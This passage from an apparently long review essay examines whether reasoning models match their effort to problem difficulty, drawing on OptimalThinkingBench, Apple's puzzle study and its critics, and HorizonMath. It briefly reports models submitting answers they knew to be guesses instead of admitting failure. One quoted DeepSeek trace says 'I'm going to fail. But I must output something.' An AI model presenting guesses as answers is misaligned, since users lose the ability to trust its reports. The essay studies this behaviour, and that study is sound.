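Llama-4-Maverick, a conventional model, wrote the questions and reference answers from a prompt that asked for questions needing no more than 10 to 20 tokens of thought. It then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept only the questions where all eight answers matched the reference. This removes ambiguous questions and most wrong reference answers, but it leaves in any mistake that Llama-4-Maverick makes every time. Llama-4-Maverick also grades other models' answers on the test.

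The filter keeps only questions that at least one conventional model can answer reliably, so reasoning models have little accuracy to gain. The easy half tests whether a model recognizes an easy question and limits its reasoning, but it can't measure how often reasoning helps with ordinary questions. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) wrongly describes the benchmark as covering 72 domains where thinking brings little or no benefit. The domains include mathematics and physics, and only the questions chosen from them are easy.

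For the hard half, the researchers started with 100 types of problem from Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They kept a type only if the small Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning mode on, beat the far larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, with reasoning mode off, by a set margin. The paper gives this margin as 10 points in one place and 30 in another. Eleven types passed, including mazes, Go problems, the 24 Game, letter counting, geometry and propositional logic. Each type has 50 questions, for a total of 550.

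This selection defines a hard problem as one where reasoning makes up for a large difference in model size, rather than relying on the usual difficulty labels. It also made conventional models, at least those similar to Qwen3, bound to look weak. Even so, on the final questions Qwen3-1.7B got 28.1% right with reasoning and Qwen3-235B got 20.4% right without it, a gap smaller than either version of the margin. Some types may have passed the filter by luck, or the final questions may be harder than the ones used for selection.

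The revised benchmark also includes math problems, with easy ones in one half and harder ones in the other. The main results below appear to exclude them.

### Charging for tokens

On the easy half, a correct answer earns less credit the longer the trace is. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the answer to question *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *T*ᵢ be the number of tokens in the trace. Under a token limit *t*, an answer counts only if its trace is shorter than the limit:

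accuracy under limit *t* = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ × [*T*ᵢ < *t*]

Here *n* is the number of questions, and the square bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Any single limit would be arbitrary, since a low one fails nearly every reasoning model and a high one ignores waste. The researchers therefore average over all limits from 0 to 1,000. A correct answer with a 300-token trace counts under every limit above 300, which is 70% of them, so it earns 0.7 points. The average over all limits simplifies to:

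easy score = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ × max(0, 1 − *T*ᵢ/1,000)

The hard score is ordinary accuracy, with no charge for tokens. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays closer to the lower one:

combined score = 2 × easy × hard / (easy + hard)

Suppose two models face four easy questions and twenty hard ones. Model A answers all four easy questions correctly, with traces of 300, 600, 900 and 1,500 tokens. It earns 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 points, for an easy score of 0.30. It solves 12 hard questions (0.60), so its combined score is 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40. Model B writes no trace. It gets three easy questions right (0.75) and six hard ones (0.30), so its combined score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.30 / 1.05 = 0.43. Model B scores slightly higher, although it answers fewer easy questions correctly and only half as many hard ones.

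Qwen3-235B nearly tied with itself, scoring 33.1 with reasoning on and 33.7 with it off. This result depends heavily on the choice of 1,000 tokens as the highest limit. If the highest limit were 10,000, the model would lose less than a tenth of its credit for using an average of 948 tokens per easy question, and its combined score with reasoning on would be about 54, well above its score with reasoning off. The choice of limit therefore reflects a judgment about how much a user minds waiting, and someone who minds less would rank the models differently.

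The penalty also applies only to tokens that a model marks as reasoning. A reasoning model would lose credit for writing several lines of working in its trace, while a conventional model can write the same lines in its visible answer without penalty.

### Results for the 33 entries

Aggarwal and colleagues report results for 33 models, counting a model twice if they tested it with reasoning both on and off. The table shows 13 of these entries. The second-to-last column counts all the text a model wrote on the hard half, including the visible answer.

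| Model | Reasoning | Easy accuracy (%) | Trace tokens, easy | Easy score | Hard accuracy (%) | Tokens, hard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 97.3 | 0 | 97.3 | 14.0 | 378 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | 96.8 | 0 | 96.8 | 14.3 | 677 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 87.6 | 0 | 87.4 | 7.6 | 1,739 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | on | 91.4 | 753 | 37.6 | 28.1 | 8,088 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 96.2 | 0 | 96.0 | 11.1 | 773 | 19.9 |
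| Qwen3-14B | on | 96.5 | 718 | 38.2 | 45.1 | 8,485 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | off | 96.6 | 0 | 96.5 | 20.4 | 769 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | on | 96.9 | 948 | 28.7 | 39.1 | 9,309 | 33.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 97.8 | 0 | 97.8 | 42.1 | 741 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 97.7 | 332 | 71.1 | 54.9 | 10,675 | 62.0 |
| Magistral-Small | on | 92.7 | 2,303 | 11.6 | 36.6 | 15,228 | 17.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | on | 94.9 | 110 | 84.3 | 49.7 | 4,032 | 62.5 |
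| o3 | on | 95.3 | 135 | 83.1 | 64.5 | 4,985 | 72.7 |

None of the 33 entries did well on both halves. OpenAI's o3 came closest, and only five entries scored above 50. Every reasoning model averaged more than 100 trace tokens on the easy questions, and most averaged more than 700. The conventional models did poorly on the hard puzzles instead. GPT-4o solved 14.0% of them, half as many as Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on.

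The best models also varied their effort most between the halves. Both o3 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 37 times as many tokens on a hard puzzle as on an easy question, compared with about 10 times for Qwen3-235B and 7 for Magistral-Small. These ratios are rough because other tables in the paper give token totals for the Qwen3 models that are about double or half the ones used here. All four models passed the weak test of writing more on harder questions, but the Qwen3 and Magistral models still wrote hundreds or thousands of unnecessary tokens on the easy ones.

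Reasoning raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on easy questions by nearly 4 points, but changed the accuracy of the Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more by less than 1 point. This fits the earlier finding that a trace can help a small model but be unnecessary for a large one. In another set of results in the appendix, which apparently includes mathematics, reasoning also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the easy half, from 95.9% to 98.1%. Reasoning may therefore help with some easy mathematics. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best budget for the easiest level of MATH-500 problems was about 1,000 tokens, and a correct answer with a trace of that length would score zero on this benchmark.

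Aggarwal and colleagues also argue that training a conventional model on a reasoning model's traces makes it worse at simple questions. Their example is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which got 85.1% of the easy questions right, compared with 94.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. But DeepSeek made the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist that got only 64.1% right, so the distilled model did better on easy questions than the model it was made from.

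In a few cases, reasoning clearly made answers worse. The researchers had each model answer a question 128 times and considered only statistically significant differences. In one trace, the model identified Ariana Grande as the singer of "Thank U, Next" but, after repeated expressions of doubt, answered Lady Gaga. In another, it correctly concluded that Russia has 11 time zones but gave 9 as its final answer.

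### Irrelevant options and other triggers

If models matched their effort to difficulty, adding irrelevant options to an easy multiple-choice question should barely lengthen the trace. OptimalThinkingBench tested this by raising the number of options from 4 to as many as 12. Averaged over five Qwen3 models, the trace grew almost linearly, by about 42 tokens per added option (*R*² = 0.94). Going from 4 options to 12 would therefore add more than 300 tokens without making the question noticeably harder. The models may consider each option in turn, even when the right one is obvious, but the experiment did not examine what the extra text contained.

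Models also wrote much more when the answer was a number. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that numbers prompt long traces because so much of the models' training used mathematics problems. Four of the five Qwen3 models showed no significant gain from reasoning on these questions. But the average gain was about 2 points, the largest of the four answer types, so the extra text may have helped a little.

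Traces were longer in science and engineering than in subjects such as history, but the extra length did not correlate significantly with the accuracy gained from reasoning (*ρ* = 0.29, *p* = 0.33). The reported *p*-values imply that the analysis compared only about 13 groups of subjects, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

On easy questions, trace length across the Qwen3 family varied between 718 and 948 tokens with no steady trend as model size increased, and the largest model wrote the most. Accuracy stayed between 96% and 97% for models with 8 billion or more parameters.

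### Prompts, routers and shorter training

The simplest remedy was to add "Don't overthink" to the prompt. This shortened Qwen3-8B's traces on the easy half from 854 tokens to 610 and barely changed its accuracy on either half, so its combined score rose from 34.7 to 43.6. The popular instruction "Let's think step-by-step" lengthened the easy traces to 1,075 tokens and lowered the combined score to 25.7, although accuracy on the hard half rose by 1.8 points.

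Another approach is to decide before answering whether a question needs reasoning. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a similar choice, sending each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model. Aggarwal and colleagues used a separate model as a router, which labelled each question simple or complex and switched Qwen3's reasoning mode off or on accordingly. They compared it with an ideal router that always switches reasoning off for the easy half and on for the hard half.

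| Model | Always off | Always on | Router | Ideal router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.1 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.6 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33.7 | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.6 |

The router beat both fixed modes for every model but closed only part of the gap. Judging by the token counts for Qwen3-8B, the router turned reasoning on for about a quarter of the easy questions and off for about 30% of the hard ones. That error rate is high given how different the two groups of questions look, and questions of intermediate difficulty would presumably be harder to sort.

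Even an ideal router only chooses between two modes, so it cannot shorten a trace that goes on too long after reasoning has started. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* found that the amount of surplus reasoning varied substantially between attempts by the same model at the same question. A router that decides once per question cannot remove that variation.

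Training for shorter traces lowered accuracy on the hard half in four of the six combinations of model and training method that the researchers tested. One method, L1, which trains a model to keep to a stated length, reduced Qwen3-8B's output on the hard half by 70% and its accuracy from 40.3% to 29.5%. But a large cut in output does not always lower accuracy. The same method raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's hard accuracy by 2.3 points while cutting its output by 81%. AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose whether to reason, also helped R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on both halves. A later method of this kind, in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), led a model to skip reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and to use it more often on harder AIME problems.

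### Too little effort or too little ability?

The hard half scores only whether an answer is correct. A model that fails a maze because it stopped searching too soon gets the same score as one that could not keep track of the grid however long it tried.

One of the benchmark's own examples shows the difficulty. A model without reasoning had to multiply and add numbers in hexadecimal, which uses sixteen digits instead of ten. It converted the first number to 57,987 instead of 58,003 and continued without checking. Aggarwal and colleagues present this as underthinking. But the model also made mistakes in the next multiplication and in converting the product back to hexadecimal, so it might well have got a check wrong too.

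The problem is worse when comparing different models, because differences in ability can outweigh differences in effort. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.1% of the hard puzzles, using an average of 741 tokens. Qwen3-235B with reasoning on solved 39.1% and used more than twelve times as many tokens.

Comparing one model with reasoning on and off is more informative, because its parameters stay the same. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 11.1% to 45.1%, a gain equal to about 38% of the puzzles it had failed. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4. The failures that reasoning fixed can reasonably count as too little effort, though the two modes may differ in more than length, since developers train models specifically for each.

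The comparison reveals little about the puzzles that a model still fails with reasoning turned on. The instruction "Don't overthink" reduced the three tested Qwen3 models' output on the hard half by 7% to 11% without a consistent change in accuracy, which suggests that a slightly larger reasoning allowance would not help the models solve many more of these puzzles. A proper test would run the same model on the same questions at several levels of effort to find where its accuracy stops rising.

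Later comparisons with newer models on other tests show that how much extra reasoning helps depends on the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning but by only 0.2 on reading comprehension. On basic arithmetic, Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models gained no accuracy when the effort setting went from low to high. By contrast, *Exstill* cites figures from DeepSeek in which a higher effort setting raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many tokens.

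The effect also varies between models on the same task. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models can recognize mock politeness. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 10 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than with no reasoning, while Qwen3.8-Max showed no clear gain at any setting. The Qwen model's remaining errors therefore seem to depend little on how long it reasons.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that run experiments on their own, found the widest range. Claude Opus named the missing mechanism in 35% of attempts at its default effort, 65% at high effort, and 92% and 93% at the two highest settings. Most of its failures at the default setting therefore came from too little effort. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no detectable improvement on the test's main score at their highest settings, although the researchers ran each task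 only once.

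## Puzzles of rising difficulty, where effort falls before the limit

OptimalThinkingBench compares very easy questions with hard ones, so it cannot show how effort changes as one kind of problem gets gradually harder. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using puzzles that grow one piece at a time. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but then wrote less near the size at which they stopped solving them, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Critics soon objected that the puzzles were unfair, and Apple revised the paper in November.

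### Four puzzles and three regimes

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because they distrusted competition problems. People did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but models did worse, which suggests that some of the older problems had leaked into the training data. Experimenters can also set the size of a puzzle exactly.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
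| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | roughly proportional to *n* |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | roughly proportional to *n* |

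The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with the conventional DeepSeek-V3. They also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and OpenAI's o3-mini, the latter at two effort settings. The Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per response. For each puzzle size, they collected 25 responses per model and ran the moves through a simulator, which rejected a solution at its first illegal move.

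The results fall into three regimes by puzzle size. On small puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds fell to almost zero accuracy, though the reasoning models did so at slightly larger sizes. Giving the conventional models as many total tokens as the reasoning models, spread over several attempts, did not change this pattern.

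The models' token counts rose with puzzle size, peaked near the point where accuracy collapsed, and then fell. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues call this decline a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales, since the models had room to write more.

Estermann and Wattenhofer had already seen something similar in March 2025. In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, they gave four reasoning models a logic puzzle called Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. No model solved a grid of more than 100 squares. The length of o3-mini's traces peaked at about that size and then declined, which they tentatively call a "frustration" effect. They did not find this effect in R1, QwQ or Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

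### Where correct solutions appear in the trace

Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every complete list of moves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and checked each one. On small puzzles, the model often found the correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. On large puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

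On the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, the accuracy of attempts fell or fluctuated as the trace went on. With five to seven disks, it rose slightly. With eight or more, almost no attempts were correct.

The method probably exaggerates how often the model moves from a correct solution to wrong ones on small puzzles. The researchers kept only the first appearance of each solution. If the model finds the right answer at once and confirms it six times, the analysis records one correct solution at the start of the trace, but it also records every new wrong attempt, wherever it appears.

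In one of their examples, Claude solves the tower with two disks, which takes three moves, and then goes back over the same solution six times. Some of this checking had a cause, since Claude wrote in its trace that the description of the goal seemed incomplete. But it kept raising the same doubt after it had settled on the sensible interpretation.

### How long the answer gets

The main objection to the study concerns the length of the answers. To move *n* disks, one has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

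*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, although the procedure stays the same.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that writing out one move takes about 10 tokens. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing of this comment.) At that rate, the written answers grow as follows:

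| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 32% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 13 or more disks, a model cannot write out the full answer, so its failure there shows nothing about its reasoning. Even 12 disks may be too many, because the prompt told the models to list every move whenever they explored a solution in the trace, and then to repeat the list as the answer. Two lists for 12 disks take about 81,900 tokens.

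However, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only a few percent of the limit. In an early version of the comment, Lawsen estimated that the models would reach the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that they wrote out the list again at every step. Commenters pointed out that they do not, and Lawsen corrected the estimate to 12 or 13 disks. In the corrected comment, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

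Lawsen now argues that the models stop because they expect the answer to be too long. The evidence comes from another user's replication, in which one response describes the pattern and adds "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". On this view, the models understand the solution but misjudge their own limits.

Only this one of Lawsen's objections offers a general explanation for the fall in effort. The explanation is plausible for 11 or 12 disks but harder to believe for eight, since models regularly write far more than the 2,550 tokens that solution needs. It also does not fit the Tents puzzle, where the answer is only the completed grid. A grid of 100 squares takes a few hundred tokens at most, yet o3-mini's traces became shorter beyond that size.

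### Objections that concern only accuracy

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen did not run enough trials for a precise estimate, but the result is easy to believe because the program is a textbook example.

The program result shows that a model can know the procedure and still fail to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues found the same thing when they put the full procedure in the prompt and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They repeated the test on Checker Jumping to check that this was not peculiar to a famous puzzle, and got the same result. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about whether carrying out a long procedure without mistakes counts as reasoning. The program result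 does little to explain why traces get shorter, because writing a program replaces the long task with a short one.

Su and colleagues' argument about accumulating errors also applies to long answers. Even if a model got 99.99% of its tokens right, only about 37% of its 10,000-token answers would be free of mistakes. Lawsen mentions this kind of argument but denies that it shows a fundamental limit, because a model might notice the problem and adapt.

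Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling causes the failures by making R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 then failed completely at Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, whereas with ordinary sampling it solved them in 18.2% of attempts and failed completely at nine disks. Randomness is therefore not the main cause. The test does not rule out an accumulation of errors, because a model can still make mistakes when it always chooses the most probable token. But accumulated errors would make answers wrong without making traces shorter.

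Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, which is much harder to find than any valid solution, although the simulator accepted any solution. If the models tried to follow that instruction, they would probably have written more, so this would not explain a fall in effort either.

### Puzzles without a solution

The clearest mistake in the original study was in River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of actors and agents, but the study included these sizes and counted every response to them as a failure. This affects both findings, because a model that recognizes an impossible puzzle and stops scores zero and produces a short trace, even though it used its tokens well.

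In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger numbers need a bigger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They argue that the main finding stands because most models already fail with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Claude typically makes its first illegal move by move four.

They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied to the argument about answer length. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually comes after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023. Cut-off answers therefore don't explain the failures. This is a good reply on accuracy, but it doesn't explain why effort falls. A model that wasn't working through the puzzle carefully would also go wrong early.

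Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four. A boat that size makes even large puzzles simple, because one pair can stay in it and take the others across one pair at a time, keeping every actor with the right agent. Moving 100 pairs this way means repeating the same pattern for 197 trips, 99 over and 98 back.

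The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The model had its lowest success rate on these cases and used the most tokens on them, which is the opposite of the decline in effort that Shojaee and colleagues describe.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

To test whether long answers lead models to reduce their effort, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini to solve the Tower of Hanoi a fixed number of moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks on. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks (2025)* also found that answer length was not the main obstacle on this puzzle, since no response reached the limit of 30,000 tokens.

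Gemini's token use still rose and then fell, even though no single request needed a long answer. The fall in total tokens means little, because an attempt that goes wrong at an early request ends there and uses few tokens. The researchers therefore rely on tokens per request, which also fell beyond the sizes the model could solve. This is the best evidence that the decline does not depend on having to write a long answer, although an attempt that fails early includes only early requests, which may need less work than later ones.

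Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the fall as the model implicitly recognizing that the puzzle is infeasible. But in another version of the test, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. This pair did worse, struggling with four or more disks, yet its token use stayed high on puzzles it could not solve. In most attempts, the two copies made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. The researchers suggest that the pair still judged the puzzle solvable.

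The same model therefore put less effort into a hopeless puzzle in one set-up and more in another. If it estimates whether it can solve the puzzle, that estimate depends heavily on how the task is presented.

A simpler possibility is that no such estimate exists. Palod and colleagues found that, in their maze-solving model, the link between trace length and difficulty disappears as problems become less like the training data. Large versions of these puzzles are probably rare on the web, as Shojaee and colleagues note for River Crossing. A model might write less about them because it has learned no long pattern to follow.

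### Open problems in mathematics

The puzzle studies used models from early 2025 on tasks that a short program can solve. More recent evidence comes from HorizonMath, a set of 113 mathematics problems, nearly all of them unsolved. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, selected problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check. Some require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. Others require an object that improves on the published record or one that nobody has yet found.

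Level 0 contains ten problems that people have solved. The researchers sorted the unsolved problems into three levels by their own judgment, from those that known techniques can probably solve (level 1) to those whose solution would be a major breakthrough (level 3). Each model attempted each problem once, at its highest reasoning setting. The table shows the average output of failed attempts only, in thousands of tokens.

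| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

From the easiest level to the hardest, output in failed attempts fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9% for GLM 5.1. Kimi K2.6's output dipped at level 1 but was slightly higher at the hardest level than at the easiest. Including successful attempts would skew the comparison because they were much shorter and nearly all came at level 0.

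Most of the decline in the first three models comes between level 0 and level 1, and each level 0 average is based on only seven failed attempts. From level 1 to level 3, the decline is 10% for Claude, 18% for Gemini and 14% for DeepSeek. The kind of problem may also differ between levels, and a problem that asks for a formula may lead models to write more than one that asks for a geometric object. The pattern is therefore suggestive, but much weaker than the one in the puzzle studies.

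For the three models whose full traces are available, Wang and colleagues also counted words that signal a change of strategy.

| Model | Changes per 1,000 tokens, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 |

The average stretch between two changes shrank from about 860 tokens to 550 for DeepSeek, and from about 690 to 290 for Kimi. Wang and colleagues conclude that models give up on individual approaches more quickly when problems are harder. This fits DeepSeek, which also wrote less overall. Kimi wrote slightly more on the hardest problems and moved between approaches more than twice as often, so it gave up on ideas sooner without giving up on the problem. Claude and Gemini do not reveal their full traces, so nobody can tell from these data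 whether they changed strategy more often. (It is also unclear how many of these changes were mistakes, given that the thought-switching penalty brought only small gains.)

In one trace, DeepSeek is asked for a formula for the volume of a knot. After trying several combinations of known constants, it writes "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and submits a formula that it has just called a guess. Wang and colleagues also found hints of time pressure in several traces, although no prompt mentioned a time limit.

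On the hardest problems, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up early only in comparison with easier problems that it failed. It still wrote 73,900 tokens on average, compared with 43,800 when it succeeded.

Another recent comparison suggests that stronger models increase their effort more on hard tasks. *TuringSpace (2026)* tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to distinguish people from programs, and compared each model's token use on the hardest and easiest quarters of the tasks. Stronger models used relatively more tokens on the hard quarter, while weaker ones used almost as many on the easy quarter as on the hard one. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, whereas Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved 32.0%. But tasks were ranked by how often the ten models failed them overall, so the strongest models may have been able to solve those in the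 hard quarter. The comparison therefore does not show what these models do with tasks they cannot solve.

### Can giving up early be rational?

A model that stops sooner on a problem it cannot solve may be doing the right thing. Suppose a model works in stretches of 10,000 tokens, and it is uncertain whether the model can solve a given problem. Each stretch has a 30% chance of solving a problem within the model's ability and no chance of solving one beyond it, so every failed stretch makes it more likely that the problem is beyond the model's ability. Suppose also that another stretch is worthwhile only if it has at least a 5% chance of success.

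If the problem initially has a 90% chance of being within reach, the model should give up after 11 failed stretches. If the initial chance is 50%, it should give up after five, because by then the next stretch has only a 4.3% chance of success. If the initial chance is 10%, the model should not start, because even the first stretch has only a 3% chance of success. A model following a sensible policy therefore spends fewer tokens on failed attempts at problems that look harder, as Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did on the open problems.

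The same policy can also produce a rise followed by a fall. Averaged over successes and failures, it uses 3.3 stretches when the problem is certainly within reach, 4.0 when the chance is 90%, 3.9 when it is 50%, and none when it is 10%. The shape that Shojaee and colleagues found is therefore not a sign of a fault by itself. (People also stop early on test items that they find too hard, which comes up again in the comparison with human thinking time.)

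Whether the drop in effort was a fault in this experiment depends partly on what the models could have gained from the unused tokens. They had no other question to use them on, and the score depended only on correct answers, so even a small chance of success would have justified more work. With eight disks, R1 still succeeded in 18.2% of attempts. If its traces were already getting shorter at that size, it was probably stopping too soon for this task.

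The evidence slightly suggests that more tokens would not have helped on the largest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models more attempts, which did not help on those puzzles, but several short attempts are not the same as one long one. The two-copy version of Gemini used more tokens without doing better, though the set-up may have made the puzzle harder. It would be easier to judge whether more tokens help if someone had made the models continue.

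Stopping early also makes sense only if the model's estimate of its chances is accurate. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a framework for stopping mid-response, distinguishes between predicting success from the question alone and deciding during the reasoning whether to stop. In the example above, the model has to do both. If its first estimate were too low, it would skip a problem it could have solved, and no later evidence would correct the mistake.

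The strongest case against the models is that they often give a wrong answer instead of admitting failure. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit* (a different paper with the same main title), tested five models on Countdown, in which the player combines three to eight numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, the models almost never said they could not solve a puzzle, even at sizes where Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers more than 65% of the time. In one example, R1 had to reach 0.3 and presented an expression that equals 0.6.

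Telling the models that they could admit failure helped only partly. Given this instruction, Qwen3-32B still attempted a puzzle it should have declined in 20% of cases, and declined one it could solve in 3.4%. The misguided attempts used two to three times as many tokens as refusals. However, Guan and colleagues call a puzzle unsolvable for a model if the model solves it in no more than half of its attempts. An attempt with a 40% chance of success is often worth making, so some of the supposed overconfidence may have been reasonable.

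Ordinary training gives a model no reason to admit failure. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess can never score lower than a refusal. Suppose instead that a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *λ*. A model with a chance *p* of being right then gains by answering only if

*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

Guan and colleagues set *λ* to 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. Because the models almost never refused on their own, they also turned failed attempts into examples of refusal by replacing the wrong answer with an apology and a summary of the work so far. After this training, the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B. Guan and colleagues report that both models kept their ability to solve puzzles.

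## Comparing model effort with human thinking time

The time people take to answer a question is another measure of its difficulty. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues found in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) that reasoning models tend to write longer traces on questions that take people longer to answer. This is the strongest evidence so far that models match their effort to difficulty.

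The team, led by the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, compared people and models on the same problems from seven tasks. They measured response time for people and the number of tokens in the trace for models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes six of the tasks. The seventh is ARC, a set of visual puzzles.

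| Task | What the solver does | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Work out a sum written in figures | 84 | 60 people for both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | Work out a sum written in words | 84 | 60 people for both formats |
| Syllogisms | Solve problems in deductive logic | 32 | 24 people |
| Argument logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
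| Relational reasoning | Infer one relation from others, such as who is tallest | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in short written scenes | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC | Infer a rule from pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Hu and Wang report that, within a task, the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response time. A correlation of that size means one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. When each task was reduced to a single average, the correlation across tasks was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC took the most.

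The figure across tasks is less impressive than it looks because it is based on seven widely spaced points. Someone solving an ARC puzzle has to find a rule and then fill in a grid, and filling in the grid alone would take much longer than adding two numbers. Almost any measure of task size would probably put arithmetic at one end and ARC at the other.

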